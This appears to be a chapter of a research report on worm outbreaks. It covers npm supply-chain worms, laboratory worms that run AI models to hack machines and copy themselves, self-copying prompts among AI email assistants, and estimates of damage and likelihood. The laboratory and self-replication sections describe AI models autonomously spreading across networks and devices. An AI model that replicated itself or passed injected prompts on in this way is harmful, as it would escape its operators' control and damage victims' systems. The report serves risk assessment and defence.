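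GitHub could remove malicious packages sooner by letting software do it automatically. It scans every new version, but a person checks each suspected case before the company acts. With 30,000 packages a day, a false alarm rate of 1 percent would block about 300 legitimate releases daily. A stricter rule for only the few hundred most popular packages would affect far fewer people and still close most of the routes a worm needs to spread.

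### Cancelled credentials

Cancelling a stolen credential stops the worm from publishing anything more with it. Postman cancelled its stolen credentials three and a half hours after the infection, long after the worm had finished publishing infected versions of its 17 packages. Cancellation is more useful against the next outbreak, because attackers can save stolen credentials and start a new campaign weeks or months later, as GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns.

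A week after the November outbreak, Wiz found that over 60 percent of the leaked npm credentials still worked. The npm credential stolen from AsyncAPI was three years old. GitHub had announced in September 2025 that it would make such credentials expire after seven days, but it introduced the changes gradually to avoid disrupting people's work.

Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* explains that ChainDrop could spread from one maintainer to another only with credentials that allowed publishing without a second identity check. This conclusion comes from reading the worm's code, so it is solid for ChainDrop but doesn't cover later versions. Eleven months after GitHub's announcement, enough of these credentials remained for the worm to infect more than 400 packages.

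Some of the 2026 versions were built to do damage if a victim cancelled the stolen credential while the worm was still running. SANS therefore advised victims not to begin the clean-up by cancelling credentials, and StepSecurity told them to remove the part of the worm that detects cancellation before changing anything.

### Waiting before installing

PostHog's infected versions were public for about five hours, and Postman's for up to eleven. In a July 2026 attack that had little connection to these worms, AsyncAPI measured an exposure of 4 hours and 20 minutes. Anyone who waited three days before installing new versions would have avoided all of these.

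In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day wait the default in Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates. Security fixes are exempt, which avoids most of the conflict with the usual advice to patch quickly. On 5 August, Sweden's national response team, CERT-SE, went further in *Ny skadlig kod sprids genom JavaScript ekosystemet* (2026), advising people not to install or update npm packages until the owners had confirmed that their releases were clean.

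The argument for waiting relies on those exposure times, because nobody has compared infection rates between projects that wait and projects that don't. ChainDrop spread widely a few weeks after Dependabot's new default took effect, but Dependabot handles only some installations. Waiting helps only if somebody finds the malware in the meantime. Security companies scan new releases themselves, so detection doesn't depend on less cautious users getting infected first.

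### Did AI write these worms?

The two main pieces of evidence for AI involvement are both weak. In September 2025, Unit 42 assessed "with moderate confidence" that a language model had generated a script in the first Shai-Hulud worm, because the script contained comments and emojis. AI-written code often contains these, but so does some human-written code, and the worm's programmer could have copied the script from elsewhere. The assessment also covers only that script, not the worm's design.

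In May 2026, TeamPCP published the source code of its version of Shai-Hulud with a note that read "Is it vibe coded? Yes." (The Register, 2026). Vibe coding means telling an AI what a program should do and accepting most of what it writes. TeamPCP would know how its code was written, but it was also seeking attention. SC World's *TeamPCP releases 'vibe coded' Shai-Hulud source code, issues challenge* describes the group's offer of $1,000 for the biggest attack. The note is also not reliable evidence about the worms of 2025, which other people may have written.

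Some of the malicious changes list "claude" as their author. Unit 42 found that the attackers had faked this name to imitate Anthropic's coding assistant, so it is not evidence that an AI wrote the changes.

AI quite likely wrote some of this code. It is unknown how much it wrote, or whether the worms' creators could have managed without it. Neither can be inferred from the worms' speed, since any script can publish dozens of packages in a few minutes.

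Malware can use AI tools it finds on a victim's machine whether or not an AI wrote it. Unit 42 describes an attack on the Nx software project, shortly before the first Shai-Hulud outbreak, as using AI command-line tools to search victims' computers. ChainDrop stole credentials for AI services, which doesn't require AI. These package worms ran fixed code, unlike the laboratory worms that consult a model as they spread.

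TeamPCP's release is also a rough test of what happens when more people can get a working worm, whether from a criminal group or from an AI. Copies appeared within days, but TechNadu's *First Shai-Hulud Worm Clones Emerge in NPM Supply Chain* reports only four malicious packages, with about 2,600 weekly downloads. On 1 June, someone with access to a Red Hat employee's account used a worm derived from the same code to infect at least 32 packages with about 80,000 weekly downloads. Both attackers could get the code, so most of the difference in spread came from access to the account.

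## Measured spread of worms that run an AI model

Measurements of adaptive worms come from laboratories. The most detailed are from the University of Toronto team, which described its prototype in June 2026. That worm took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network. By comparison, WannaCry infected all 50 machines on another laboratory's network in 14 minutes.

### The Toronto experiment

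*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes 15 separate runs of a worm on an isolated network of virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical hardware). The machines imitated a company network with Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. The worm used a freely downloadable AI model that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip most AI models run on. Each run started with one copy of the worm and lasted seven days without human help.

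Five of the 33 machines represented computers with a GPU. After taking over one of these, the worm could set up another copy of the model there. Copies of the worm on the other 28 machines had to use a model running elsewhere.

On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and left a working copy on 20.4. (The paper also gives the share of machines taken over as 73.8 percent, but 23.1 of 33 is 70 percent.) The longest chain of copies in a run averaged 5.1 generations, counting a copy made directly from the starting machine as the first. Two runs reached a seventh generation.

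The worm failed most often at taking control of a machine. It identified the right weakness in 82 percent of attempts, but only 44 percent of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded. Once it had control, it copied itself 88 percent of the time. Two thirds of the failed takeovers came from mistakes in the code the model wrote, usually after it had chosen a suitable approach.

Copies of the worm kept retrying machines that earlier copies had failed to enter, so it got further than expected from its success rate per attempt. If each attempt had an independent 44 percent chance of success, at least one of three attempts on a machine would succeed 82 percent of the time. The attempts were not independent, because some machines were harder to enter than others.

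The worm could change its own code, so the researchers checked each machine directly for a running copy as well as reading the worm's logs. This makes their counts more reliable than almost any figure from a real outbreak.

### A straight line instead of a curve

The number of infected machines rose in roughly a straight line at first and then more slowly. The researchers attribute the slow pace to the hundreds of model calls (each a request to the model and its answer) that each target required. They attribute the later slowdown to the size of the network and to the remaining machines being harder to infect.

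Slow attacks alone would not produce a straight line. If every new copy attacked as fast as the first, growth would still start out exponential, with a longer doubling time. Infecting half the network in five days works out at 3.3 machines a day. If that pace held from the beginning, the first copy infected about 3.3 machines a day. By the fifth day there were about 16 copies, and half the targets were already infected. Even after adjusting for the shortage of clean machines, an infection rate of only 0.4 per copy per day was then enough to keep up that pace, about an eighth of the first copy's rate.

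Shared computing power is a likely cause. The researchers had 30 GPUs and wanted to run several test networks at once, so a shared pool of GPUs handled all the model calls. If the pool was already busy, extra copies of the worm would have lengthened the queue without adding many attacks. The researchers warn that the pool may have made their measured times too short, since a real worm starting with one GPU could hit a bottleneck. But the pool could also have hidden some later acceleration, when captured GPUs would have added capacity. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm set up both the model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts.

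Even without a shared pool, a copy on a machine with no GPU extends the worm's reach but adds no computing power, so growth depends on how often the worm captures a machine that can run the model. If one GPU machine could take over 3.3 others a day, and 15 percent of those had a GPU, as in the Toronto network, the number of GPU machines would double every 1.4 days. If only 1 percent had one, doubling would take 21 days. These times are only illustrations, because the 3.3 comes from the pool and not from a single GPU, but the second would be 15 times the first at any takeover rate.

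### WannaCry and NotPetya on 50 machines

For *How Fast Does Malware Leveraging EternalBlue Propagate?* (2024), Nguyen, Alain and colleagues released two older worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, ten times each on a laboratory network of 50 virtual Windows 7 machines. WannaCry took an average of 836 seconds to infect every machine, and NotPetya took 1,454. On average, WannaCry infected slightly more machines in a minute than the Toronto prototype did in a day.

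WannaCry sped up for about the first 700 seconds, infecting up to 16 machines in 100 seconds, but its growth was not exponential. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that 50 machines may be too few to show exponential growth.

NotPetya spent more than 20 minutes searching the network and waiting before it infected a second machine, then infected about one every five seconds. The first machine infected all 49 others before any of them finished their own wait, so the worm didn't spread like an epidemic. At that pace, the first machine could have infected about 240 machines in 20 minutes, so the other copies would have added to the spread only in a network several times larger.

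The growth equation leads to the same conclusion. Growth stays close to exponential only while few machines are infected, say up to a tenth. That means the first five machines on a network of 50, or a little over two doublings, and the first three on a network of 33. Code Red, which infected 360,000 machines, would have doubled 15 times before reaching a tenth of them. A slow start or a lucky guess can easily obscure exponential growth over two doublings, but not over 15.

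When Nguyen and colleagues gave the same 50 machines a larger range of addresses to search, WannaCry took nearly twice as long, 1,614 seconds. In the earlier test by Chernikova and colleagues, some vulnerable machines never seemed to become infected. Nguyen and colleagues think this may be because the earlier team counted a machine only once it started searching for others. Their own test counted it as soon as the worm started running on it.

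The test times don't show how fast WannaCry grew in 2017. Every machine in the test was vulnerable and on the same local network, whereas the real worm also searched the internet, where machines it could infect were sparse.

### Three weeks or 300 years

Any prediction of a large outbreak from the Toronto result depends almost entirely on which curve the forecaster fits to the data.

Going from one infected machine to half of 33 takes about four doublings. Over five days, that gives a doubling time of about 1.2 days. At that rate, the worm would infect 360,000 machines, as many as Code Red did, in about three weeks, after 18.5 doublings. If it instead kept infecting 3.3 machines a day, its average over the five days, it would need about 300 years.

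Fitting the logistic equation, which accounts for the network's small size, gives an early doubling time of exactly one day. The Toronto runs continued for two days past the halfway point, so they provide a modest test of all three curves.

| Assumed growth | Infected machines after seven days | Time to infect 360,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 1.2 days | 50, more than the network contained | About three weeks |
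| Logistic equation, doubling daily at first | 26 | About 18 days for half of them |
| Straight line, 3.3 a day | 23 | About 300 years |
| Measured average | 20.4 | Unknown |

The straight line comes closest to the measurement, but extending it to a large network would be a mistake. That would assume 100,000 copies infect no more machines a day than the first few did, even though captured GPUs would add at least some computing power.

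The three-week figure assumes even more, including that every copy attacks as fast as the first, which did not happen even in the test. It also assumes that the worm finds 360,000 machines as weak as those in the laboratory and that nobody interrupts it. Neither figure is a forecast. Both match the number of infected machines at the start and on the fifth day, but they differ by a factor of about 5,000.

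### An easy network

The Toronto team built its network to test whether the worm could reason about different targets, and made the network easy to attack in other respects. Every machine had at least one weakness the worm could exploit. The machines could all reach one another, which the researchers call a worst case. They had no antivirus software, active firewall or monitoring for intruders.

Every machine in the Toronto test had a weakness, which probably raised the worm's speed as well as its reach. Only about one internet address in 12,000 belonged to a machine that Code Red could infect, but its infections still doubled every 23 minutes because a failed attempt took only a few seconds. An adaptive worm may spend hours on a machine before giving up. If only one machine in ten had a usable weakness, and the worm spent just as long on the others, the Toronto pace would fall from 3.3 new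 infections a day to one every three days. The worm might give up sooner on machines without a usable weakness, but the test didn't include any.

Nobody cleaned infected machines, so the removal rate was zero and the outbreak could not die out. The experiment therefore leaves open whether the worm would have stayed above the take-off threshold in a company with working defences. The researchers say the results don't show that it could find scarce targets in a well-protected network or survive while defenders were looking for it.

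Using a relatively small model also held the worm back, as did the researchers' decision to leave out features that would have made it harder to detect. The researchers expect coding errors to become less common as models improve, but even raising the takeover rate from 44 to 100 percent would only a little more than double the worm's speed. Faster hardware could matter more. If model calls determine how fast the worm spreads, calls that took a tenth of the time would cut the time to the halfway point from five days to half a day.

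### Patching and other defences

The Toronto team's main claim about defence, made by Papernot, is that patching known flaws stopped older worms but would not stop this one. This overstates how well patching worked against older worms, since Conficker persisted long after a patch was available. But the results do support the claim about the new worm, which got into different machines through different weaknesses.

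Three of the machines had flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. The worm read public advisories while it ran and took full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the machines, the public material already contained instructions for exploiting the flaw. This is good evidence that a worm could use new information quickly, but weaker evidence that it could work out an exploit from an announcement alone.

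Patching still helps, since each patch removes one way in and a machine with no remaining weakness is safe. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, by an outside group, concludes that patching, cancelling stolen credentials, isolating machines and dividing networks would still interrupt the worm's spread. The group did not test these defences itself and cites the Toronto paper for them. It considers the experiment better evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can stay hidden.

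The Toronto team gives similar advice. It recommends using AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers find them, removing software that machines don't need, dividing networks into small parts, and checking identity and permission for every request instead of automatically trusting those from inside the network. The seven-day runs tested none of these measures.

An adaptive worm could be difficult to filter by a shared signature, but the prototype behaved consistently enough for monitoring software to recognise it. The researchers attribute this consistency to the features they left out and think a future attacker could change it.

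The worm's slow pace helps defenders most by giving them time to isolate infected machines. If the first copy infected 3.3 machines a day, isolating each infected machine within about seven hours on average would have kept the worm from spreading widely. At the lower rate of 0.4 machines a day per copy, defenders would have had two and a half days. People could act within these times if they knew which machines were infected.

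Containing WannaCry would have required automatic isolation of infected machines. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, nearly 20 percent of infections happened less than 50 seconds after the infecting machine caught the worm. If software had isolated every machine 50 seconds after it caught the worm, each would have infected about 0.2 others, and an average outbreak would have ended at one or two machines. Detection, alerts and isolation would all have to fit within those 50 seconds.

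Defenders may also be able to concentrate on the machines that run the model. The Toronto researchers point out that there is no single place to shut the worm down, but five GPU machines are easier to find and isolate than 33. Without those five, the remaining copies could not plan new attacks unless they could reach a model elsewhere.

### Faster copies on rarer machines

A month before the Toronto paper, Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model that copied itself along a chain of four servers on three continents. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The longest chains in the Toronto runs were much slower, averaging about 33 hours per generation.

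The conditions in the Palisade test were very different. Each server had a powerful data-centre GPU, so every copy could run its own model at full speed. Each target had one easy weakness and no defences, and the researchers chose in advance which machine each copy would attack next. In separate trials against the first target, the same model succeeded in 16 of 48 attempts, excluding runs in which it refused the task. If the later targets were equally hard, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries.

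A chain can be used to measure how long one step takes, but not how fast an outbreak would grow, because each copy has only one target. Roughly, if every copy attacked one new machine every 54 minutes and succeeded a third of the time, the number of copies would double about every two hours. That is slower than Code Red but much faster than the Toronto worm. This growth would last only as long as the worm kept finding vulnerable, reachable servers with data-centre GPUs, which are far less common than ordinary computers.

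Most of the published doubts from outside experts concern Palisade's study, not Toronto's. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and says the results might look far less alarming in a company with even moderate monitoring. The same objection applies to the Toronto network, which had no monitoring.

Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes of model files around a company's network would attract attention. A 200-gigabyte transfer would also take about 27 minutes on an otherwise idle connection of one gigabit a second, and about four and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. The Toronto design largely avoids these problems because most of its copies don't carry the model. Using a smaller model would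 also reduce the amount of data to transfer, which is one reason to take small models seriously.

### Small models on household devices

Household devices, by contrast, exist in vast numbers, but each has very little computing power. Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) warned that AI worms on such devices might be only months away. Its evidence comes from several separate tests.

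The first question was whether such hardware could run a useful model. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers split a model with 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) across 15 TV boxes costing about $55 each, none of which had enough memory to hold it alone. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, so 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes.

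Zhou and Freeman also tested whether a model could get itself running on unfamiliar hardware. A model with nine billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine types. Conventional malware needs a version that suits each kind of device, but a model might work out the differences itself, which would let a worm reach more devices.

The third test came closest to an actual worm. The researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put a worm on one of them. Its task was to find the others, copy itself to each and get a working model running there. With GLM-5.2, a larger freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the worm reached all eight in four of five trials. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

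No small model completed the whole process, and the successful test did not use real household devices. The test devices also required no login. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) describes the tests as simplified, with some security steps removed. Saxton notes that the researchers therefore treat the results as an upper bound, and quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

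The "months away" estimate assumes that small models keep improving at their past rate. Zhou and Freeman calculated that, at that rate, one would match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026, and they think small self-copying models may be possible soon after. A model that matched GLM-5.2 would succeed on the simplified test, where devices don't ask for a password, but a worm would still have to get into devices that do. Many of those have weak passwords, as Mirai showed in 2016.

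Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the test was "engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate what the headline claimed. His reasons, as Nolan reports them, were that the researchers' own software started the AI programs, their instructions told the programs to spread, and the machines required no login. The missing login is a serious limitation. The instruction to spread matters only if the concern is that an AI will decide to copy itself, since a criminal releasing a worm would give it the same instruction. Kurtzer is right about what the experiment demonstrated, but his objections don't concern the trend on which the forecast depends.

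Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to be slow, with a doubling time of days. The TV boxes make that plausible. If an attack on one device took 200 model calls of 200 tokens each (both invented numbers), the 15 boxes would need more than 28 hours to finish it. They would have to capture another 15 boxes before a second copy of the model could run. Attacks on identical boxes should go faster after the first, and a smaller model would need fewer boxes to run.

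One result suggests that such a worm could speed up as it spread. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as high as 84 percent in later ones. All else equal, that would nearly double the infection rate. Further gains would be limited because the success rate can't exceed 100 percent. A worm with fixed code can't improve this way, so its infection rate usually only falls as computer owners respond.

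Even with a slow doubling time of three days, one infected device would become a million in about two months if nobody intervened. To keep the worm from taking off, owners would have to clean or unplug infected devices within 4.3 days on average. That would be easy for a company's security staff, but few people would notice that a television box was running slowly, and fewer would know what to do about it.

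### Prompts that copy themselves

Cohen and colleagues demonstrated self-copying text, which the Toronto paper describes as a prompt that spread among AI email assistants when they retrieved stored messages and forwarded text to one another. ClawWorm did something similar among AI agents.

How fast an outbreak grows depends on the share of assistants that obey such a prompt, which a test can measure, but also on how many other assistants each one contacts and how long the text stays where the assistant will read it again. If an affected assistant wrote to 20 others a day and 3 percent of them passed the text on, it would affect an average of 0.6 others a day. The outbreak would die out if the text disappeared after one day but grow if it remained for two, because each assistant would then affect 1.2 others.

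The speed of such a worm depends on how often assistants process messages. In the earlier example of an email worm, each tenfold increase took two hours because people were slow to open their mail. If assistants processed the same messages automatically within a minute, the doubling time would be about 18 seconds, close to Slammer's. Requiring a person's approval before an assistant sends anything would bring back most of the delay.

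## What an outbreak would cost and how likely one is

NotPetya was probably the most expensive worm so far, at around $10 billion, although it infected far fewer machines than ILOVEYOU. The chance of another attack like it is even harder to estimate than the cost, because only two worms since 2009 have destroyed data and done at least $1 billion of damage.

### How infections become losses

Much of the cost of an outbreak comes from interrupted work. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, collected the losses that eight large companies reported after NotPetya. The drug company Merck lost about $670 million, the delivery company FedEx $400 million and Maersk $300 million. At Nuance, which transcribes dictation for hospitals, lost revenue made up $68 million of the $92 million total. Repairs were a larger share at the food company Mondelez, where investigating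 the attack and restoring networks made up $84 million of the $180 million total.

Companies that could work without computers for a while lost less. Maersk's volume fell by only 20 percent because staff handled the rest by hand. The advertising group WPP lost about $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully connected.

The interruption also affects companies with no infected machines. A manufacturer whose parts are stuck in a port has to stop work even if its own computers are fine. Merck could not fill some vaccine orders.

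Recovery takes much longer when a worm destroys data than when it only congests networks. Slammer's disruption lasted many hours and eased as operators filtered its traffic. After NotPetya, Maersk needed ten days to reinstall its machines, and FedEx's European business was still doing some work by hand six weeks later. Halstead and Righetti therefore limit their estimates to worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines. By their count, only four of the 17 major worms between 1999 and 2017 did so: ILOVEYOU, SirCam (an email worm of 2001), WannaCry and NotPetya.

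### What NotPetya cost

The eight companies' losses add up to $1.8 billion. Crosignani and colleagues then looked for losses further along the supply chain. They identified 233 customers of the eight companies and compared their profits with those of similar firms in the same industry, country and size group. After the attack, the customers' annual profits fell by 1.3 percent of their assets relative to the comparison firms, which is about a quarter of a typical firm's profit. A conservative total is $7.3 billion, four times the direct losses. (Halstead and Righetti call this lost revenue in their main text, but it is lost profit.)

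Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most of the damage that spread beyond the eight victims. The victims' 320 suppliers showed no significant loss, and neither did the customers' own customers. Many affected customers borrowed from their banks to get through the disruption, and some later switched suppliers.

The two figures total $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. This could overstate the loss to the whole economy. When a company loses $1 million of profit to a rival, the economy loses nothing, but comparing the two firms would show a gap of $2 million. Some sales were also delayed rather than lost. The skincare company Beiersdorf said €35 million of sales had moved from one quarter to the next.

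The estimate could also be too low, because the study left out firms in Ukraine and Russia, government agencies, hospitals and companies that don't publish accounts. Halstead and Righetti calculate that including these victims would raise the total to roughly $17 billion. Ukraine had about three quarters of the infections but adds little to that total in dollars. Its finance minister put the damage at 0.5 percent of national output, or about $560 million. Incomes there were 10 to 20 times lower than in the other affected countries, so each dollar lost probably did more harm.

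Halstead and Righetti also scaled up the minister's figure by each country's income and number of infections, which gave only $2.6 billion worldwide. That is hard to believe when eight companies alone reported $1.8 billion. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary" at the time.

Early estimates of NotPetya's cost were lower still. Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $53 Billion* (2017), published four weeks after the attack, quotes a figure of $850 million from the risk-modelling firm Cyence. Merck and Maersk had not yet announced their losses, which alone exceeded that figure. The best available estimate is about $10 billion, but the true cost could easily be half or twice that.

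### WannaCry and the older worms

The evidence for WannaCry's cost is weaker. Halstead and Righetti found no careful estimate of the total, so they made two of their own. For one, they multiplied NotPetya's cost per infection, about $17,000, by WannaCry's 230,000 infections to get $4 billion. They treat this as an upper limit because WannaCry did less damage to each machine and victims could sometimes recover their files. But the $17,000 figure depends on a doubtful count of 664,000 NotPetya infections. If the true count were half that, the cost per infection would double and the upper limit for WannaCry would rise to $8 billion.

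The other estimate is based on WannaCry's cost to England's National Health Service. A published study estimated the cost to hospitals and specialist clinics at about £6 million, and Halstead and Righetti infer a worldwide cost of around $1 billion from it. The British health department estimated £92 million. If the rest of the world economy had suffered in proportion to the health service, the worldwide cost would be $4.4 billion using the study's figure and $68 billion using the department's. Halstead and Righetti's range of $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry is therefore a judgement, and its upper end is uncertain.

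Much larger figures circulate for older email worms, such as $65 billion for SoBig and $67 billion for MyDoom. Both come from a list compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, who warns that almost none of his sources explain their methods. Where sources disagreed, he used the highest figure to show that even the high estimates of cyberattack losses were lower than many people claimed. Estimates for SoBig at a 2003 congressional hearing ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. The man who wrote Melissa, a 1999 email worm, admitted in his plea agreement to more than $80 million of damage, but one of Johansmeyer's sources put it at over $1 billion.

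Many of the largest damage estimates came from Mi2g, a security firm that did not publish its model and gained publicity from high numbers. According to Halstead and Righetti, its data imply that annual damage from major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003. A survey of hundreds of American IT staff found a 1.6-fold rise over the same period. Applying the survey's growth rate to Mi2g's 1999 figure gives $4 billion for 2003, compared with Mi2g's $120 billion. The old totals could well be ten or more times too high, so they can't show what a future worm would cost.

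### Why WannaCry would not have cost trillions

To see how bad an outbreak could get, Halstead and Righetti imagine WannaCry with no kill switch and with a flaw that nobody had patched. They start from 230,000 infections and $2 billion of damage after seven hours, and assume that infections keep doubling about every 1.2 hours at a constant cost per infection. The damage reaches $6 billion after two more hours, $66 billion after six and $674 billion after ten. After 13, the worm has infected all of the roughly 400 million computers with the old software and done $3.9 trillion of damage, nearly 5 percent of the world's annual output.

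They call this model naive and give several reasons to reject its upper end. One is saturation, though its effect is smaller than might be expected. A logistic model with the same starting point and growth rate has about half of the 400 million infected after 13 hours, when the naive model has all of them infected. Reaching 90 percent takes less than four more hours.

The number of machines a worm can reach matters more. If there had been no patch, WannaCry could have reached between 8 million and 42 million machines, based on the rough split given earlier between patched, shielded and exposed machines. At the model's cost of nearly $9,000 per machine, the damage would be $72 billion to $360 billion.

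Defenders would also have used those 13 hours to disconnect machines and block traffic. An attacker could make the worm wait before destroying anything so that fewer people noticed it, but the delay would make the worm harder to write. Halstead and Righetti consider damage above $200 billion less plausible after allowing for saturation and defenders' response.

The cost per infection should fall as well. Suppose a company with 1,000 computers has to close for a week once 100 are infected, at a cost of $5 million, and cleaning each machine costs $350. With 100 infections, it loses $5.04 million, or about $50,000 per machine. With all 1,000 infected, it loses $5.35 million, which is only 6 percent more in total and comes to $5,350 per machine. Halstead and Righetti think this effect makes even $100 billion less plausible, though they describe that as a subjective guess.

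The effect could run the other way between companies. NotPetya's victims had rivals with working computers, and customers who could switch to those rivals lost less. If an outbreak disabled most of an industry, customers would have few alternatives, and the victims would compete for the same repair staff and replacement machines.

Two other estimates extrapolate from NotPetya's damage to Ukraine. The first applies the finance minister's figure for Ukraine's loss, 0.5 percent of output, to the whole world, which gives $408 billion. The second uses an official's claim that 5 percent of Ukraine's computers were beyond repair. Replacing 5 percent of the world's two billion computers at $500 each would cost $50 billion, not counting lost work. (Halstead and Righetti give $25 billion, but that doesn't match their inputs.)

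### The insurers' scenarios

Halstead and Righetti estimate that a major worm today would cost $10 billion to $150 billion. The upper figure comes from the Cambridge ransomware scenario mentioned earlier. CyRiM, a Singapore research project that Lloyd's helped to found, describes the scenario in full in *Bashe attack* (2019). In it, malware spread by email encrypts 30 million devices within 24 hours, according to Lloyd's (*Global ransomware attack could cost businesses almost $200bn, new study finds*).

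The mildest version would cost $85 billion. Lost production and spending account for $50 billion of that, cleanup for $8 billion and ransoms for $1 billion. The other $26 billion falls on companies and customers that the malware never infected. Two more severe versions, in which the malware can attack more kinds of computer, would cost $159 billion and $193 billion. Insurers would pay between $10 billion and $27 billion, so victims would bear most of the losses. CyRiM presents these figures as a stress test for insurers, not a prediction.

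The scenario's average cost is about $2,800 per infected device, far below NotPetya's $17,000. At $2,800 each, the 8 million to 42 million machines that an unpatched WannaCry might have reached would cost $23 billion to $117 billion, which is within the range Halstead and Righetti chose.

The scenario's losses may be too low. Its indirect losses are less than half of its direct losses, whereas Crosignani and colleagues found that NotPetya's indirect losses were four times its direct ones. Using their ratio would raise the mildest version's losses to about $295 billion. That figure is too high, because NotPetya's victims included a shipping company and a delivery company, which have unusually many customers who depend on them, and in a global outbreak many of those customers would already be direct victims. Still, the difference between the ratios means that losses could exceed $150 billion.

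The range's lower limit of $10 billion is also debatable, because WannaCry probably cost less. Halstead and Righetti use a lower limit of $1 billion in some later calculations. Even that much damage would be at the threshold for catastrophic risk in SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI. OpenAI's safety policy tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion of damage.

### How often major worms appear

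Of the 17 major worms that Halstead and Righetti take from Johansmeyer's list, 13 appeared between 1999 and 2004, two in 2007 and 2008, and two in 2017. The list includes only worms that affected a significant number of companies and had a public damage estimate above $800 million, so it depends on the same poor estimates. It omits Blaster, for instance. But the decline in major worms is too steep to be explained only by which worms had damage estimates.

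Writing malware has also become more work. A study cited by Halstead and Righetti estimated that the average malware sample took about one person-month of work in 2000 and ten in 2018. It estimated that ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks.

WannaCry and NotPetya are the only worms since 2009 that destroyed data and cost at least $1 billion. Two attacks in about 16 years is a rate of 13 percent a year. Together they caused about $11 billion in damage, an average of somewhat under $1 billion a year.

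The 13 percent figure is a weak basis for a forecast. The two attacks used exploits from the same leak and came within seven weeks of each other, in the same year. If we count years with an attack instead of individual attacks, the chance of at least one in a given year is closer to 6 percent. Even if the two attacks were independent, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the rate would run from one attack every 66 years to one every two years.

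### Whether exploits are the bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti argue that such worms are rare because very few people can write the exploits these worms need. They define an "elite exploit" as one that requires no action by the user, gives the attacker at least an administrator's control, and works on more than ten million machines.

Such exploits are expensive. Analysts at the National Security Agency reportedly spent nearly a year on the one that WannaCry later used. Brokers who resell exploits to governments pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite one, while criminals can buy ransomware to use as a payload for about $1,000. If ordinary hackers could write elite exploits, there would be many for sale and the price would collapse. The timing of the 2017 outbreaks is also consistent with few hackers being able to write them, since WannaCry and NotPetya both followed soon after the agency's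 exploit leaked.

But the leak also shows that building a highly damaging worm takes more than an exploit. Anyone could download the stolen tools, and tens of thousands of professional hackers presumably knew about them, but only North Korea and Russia turned them into highly damaging worms before most owners had patched. WannaCry contained serious mistakes even though a state was behind it. The rest of the work must therefore be difficult too, at least when it has to be done in a few weeks.

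A worm may not always need an elite exploit either. The package worms of 2025 and 2026 spread with stolen credentials, and the Toronto prototype used many ordinary weaknesses. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a worm might combine several weaker exploits, rely on people visiting an infected website, or change its own code. They leave these possibilities out of their estimate, so it covers only one way AI could lead to an expensive outbreak.

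### Who would release one

Not everyone who could write a destructive worm would want to release it. Of the 17 major worms, a quarter were clearly written to make money, and perhaps another quarter were meant to cause widespread destruction. Some worm writers mainly wanted to show off. There are perhaps a million hobbyist hackers in the world, and Halstead and Righetti think it almost certain that at least one of them would release a destructive worm in a given year if they could.

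Organised criminals have more to lose, and they often earn more from quiet attacks. A gang that demands ransoms through a worm also has to negotiate with thousands of small victims instead of a few rich ones. Apart from selling fake anti-virus software, Conficker's creators made little use of the machines they had infected, reportedly because the worm had become too notorious.

States have similar reasons to hold back. WannaCry's payment addresses received only about $250,000. North Korea has made far more from targeted thefts, including $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. NotPetya damaged Russian companies as well as Ukrainian ones, and Russia has not released another worm like it.

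### Capability × willingness × damage

Halstead and Righetti combine these judgements in a simple formula. They divide attackers into five classes. For each class, C is the chance that its members are capable of making a destructive worm, and W is the chance that at least one of them would be willing to release it within a year. The chance of an attack from that class is

p = C × W

The chance of at least one attack from any class is

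P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

and the expected loss is P × D, where D is the damage from one attack. A 20 percent chance of a $10 billion attack, for example, is an expected loss of $2 billion a year. The formula covers only the first major worm of the year, because that worm could inspire imitators or frighten people into improving their security.

Capability has two parts, writing the exploit and doing everything else. The first four columns below show the authors' median estimates assuming no further progress in AI, and the last column is the product of the percentages.

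| Attackers | Can write the exploit | Can do the rest | At least one willing | Chance of an attack in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | About 0% | 1% | 99% | About 0% |
| Individual professionals | 0.1% | 8% | 85% | 0.007% |
| Criminal groups | 6% | 33% | 4% | 0.08% |
| States such as North Korea | 33% | 100% | 4% | 1.3% |
| The most capable states | 95% | 100% | 3% | 2.9% |

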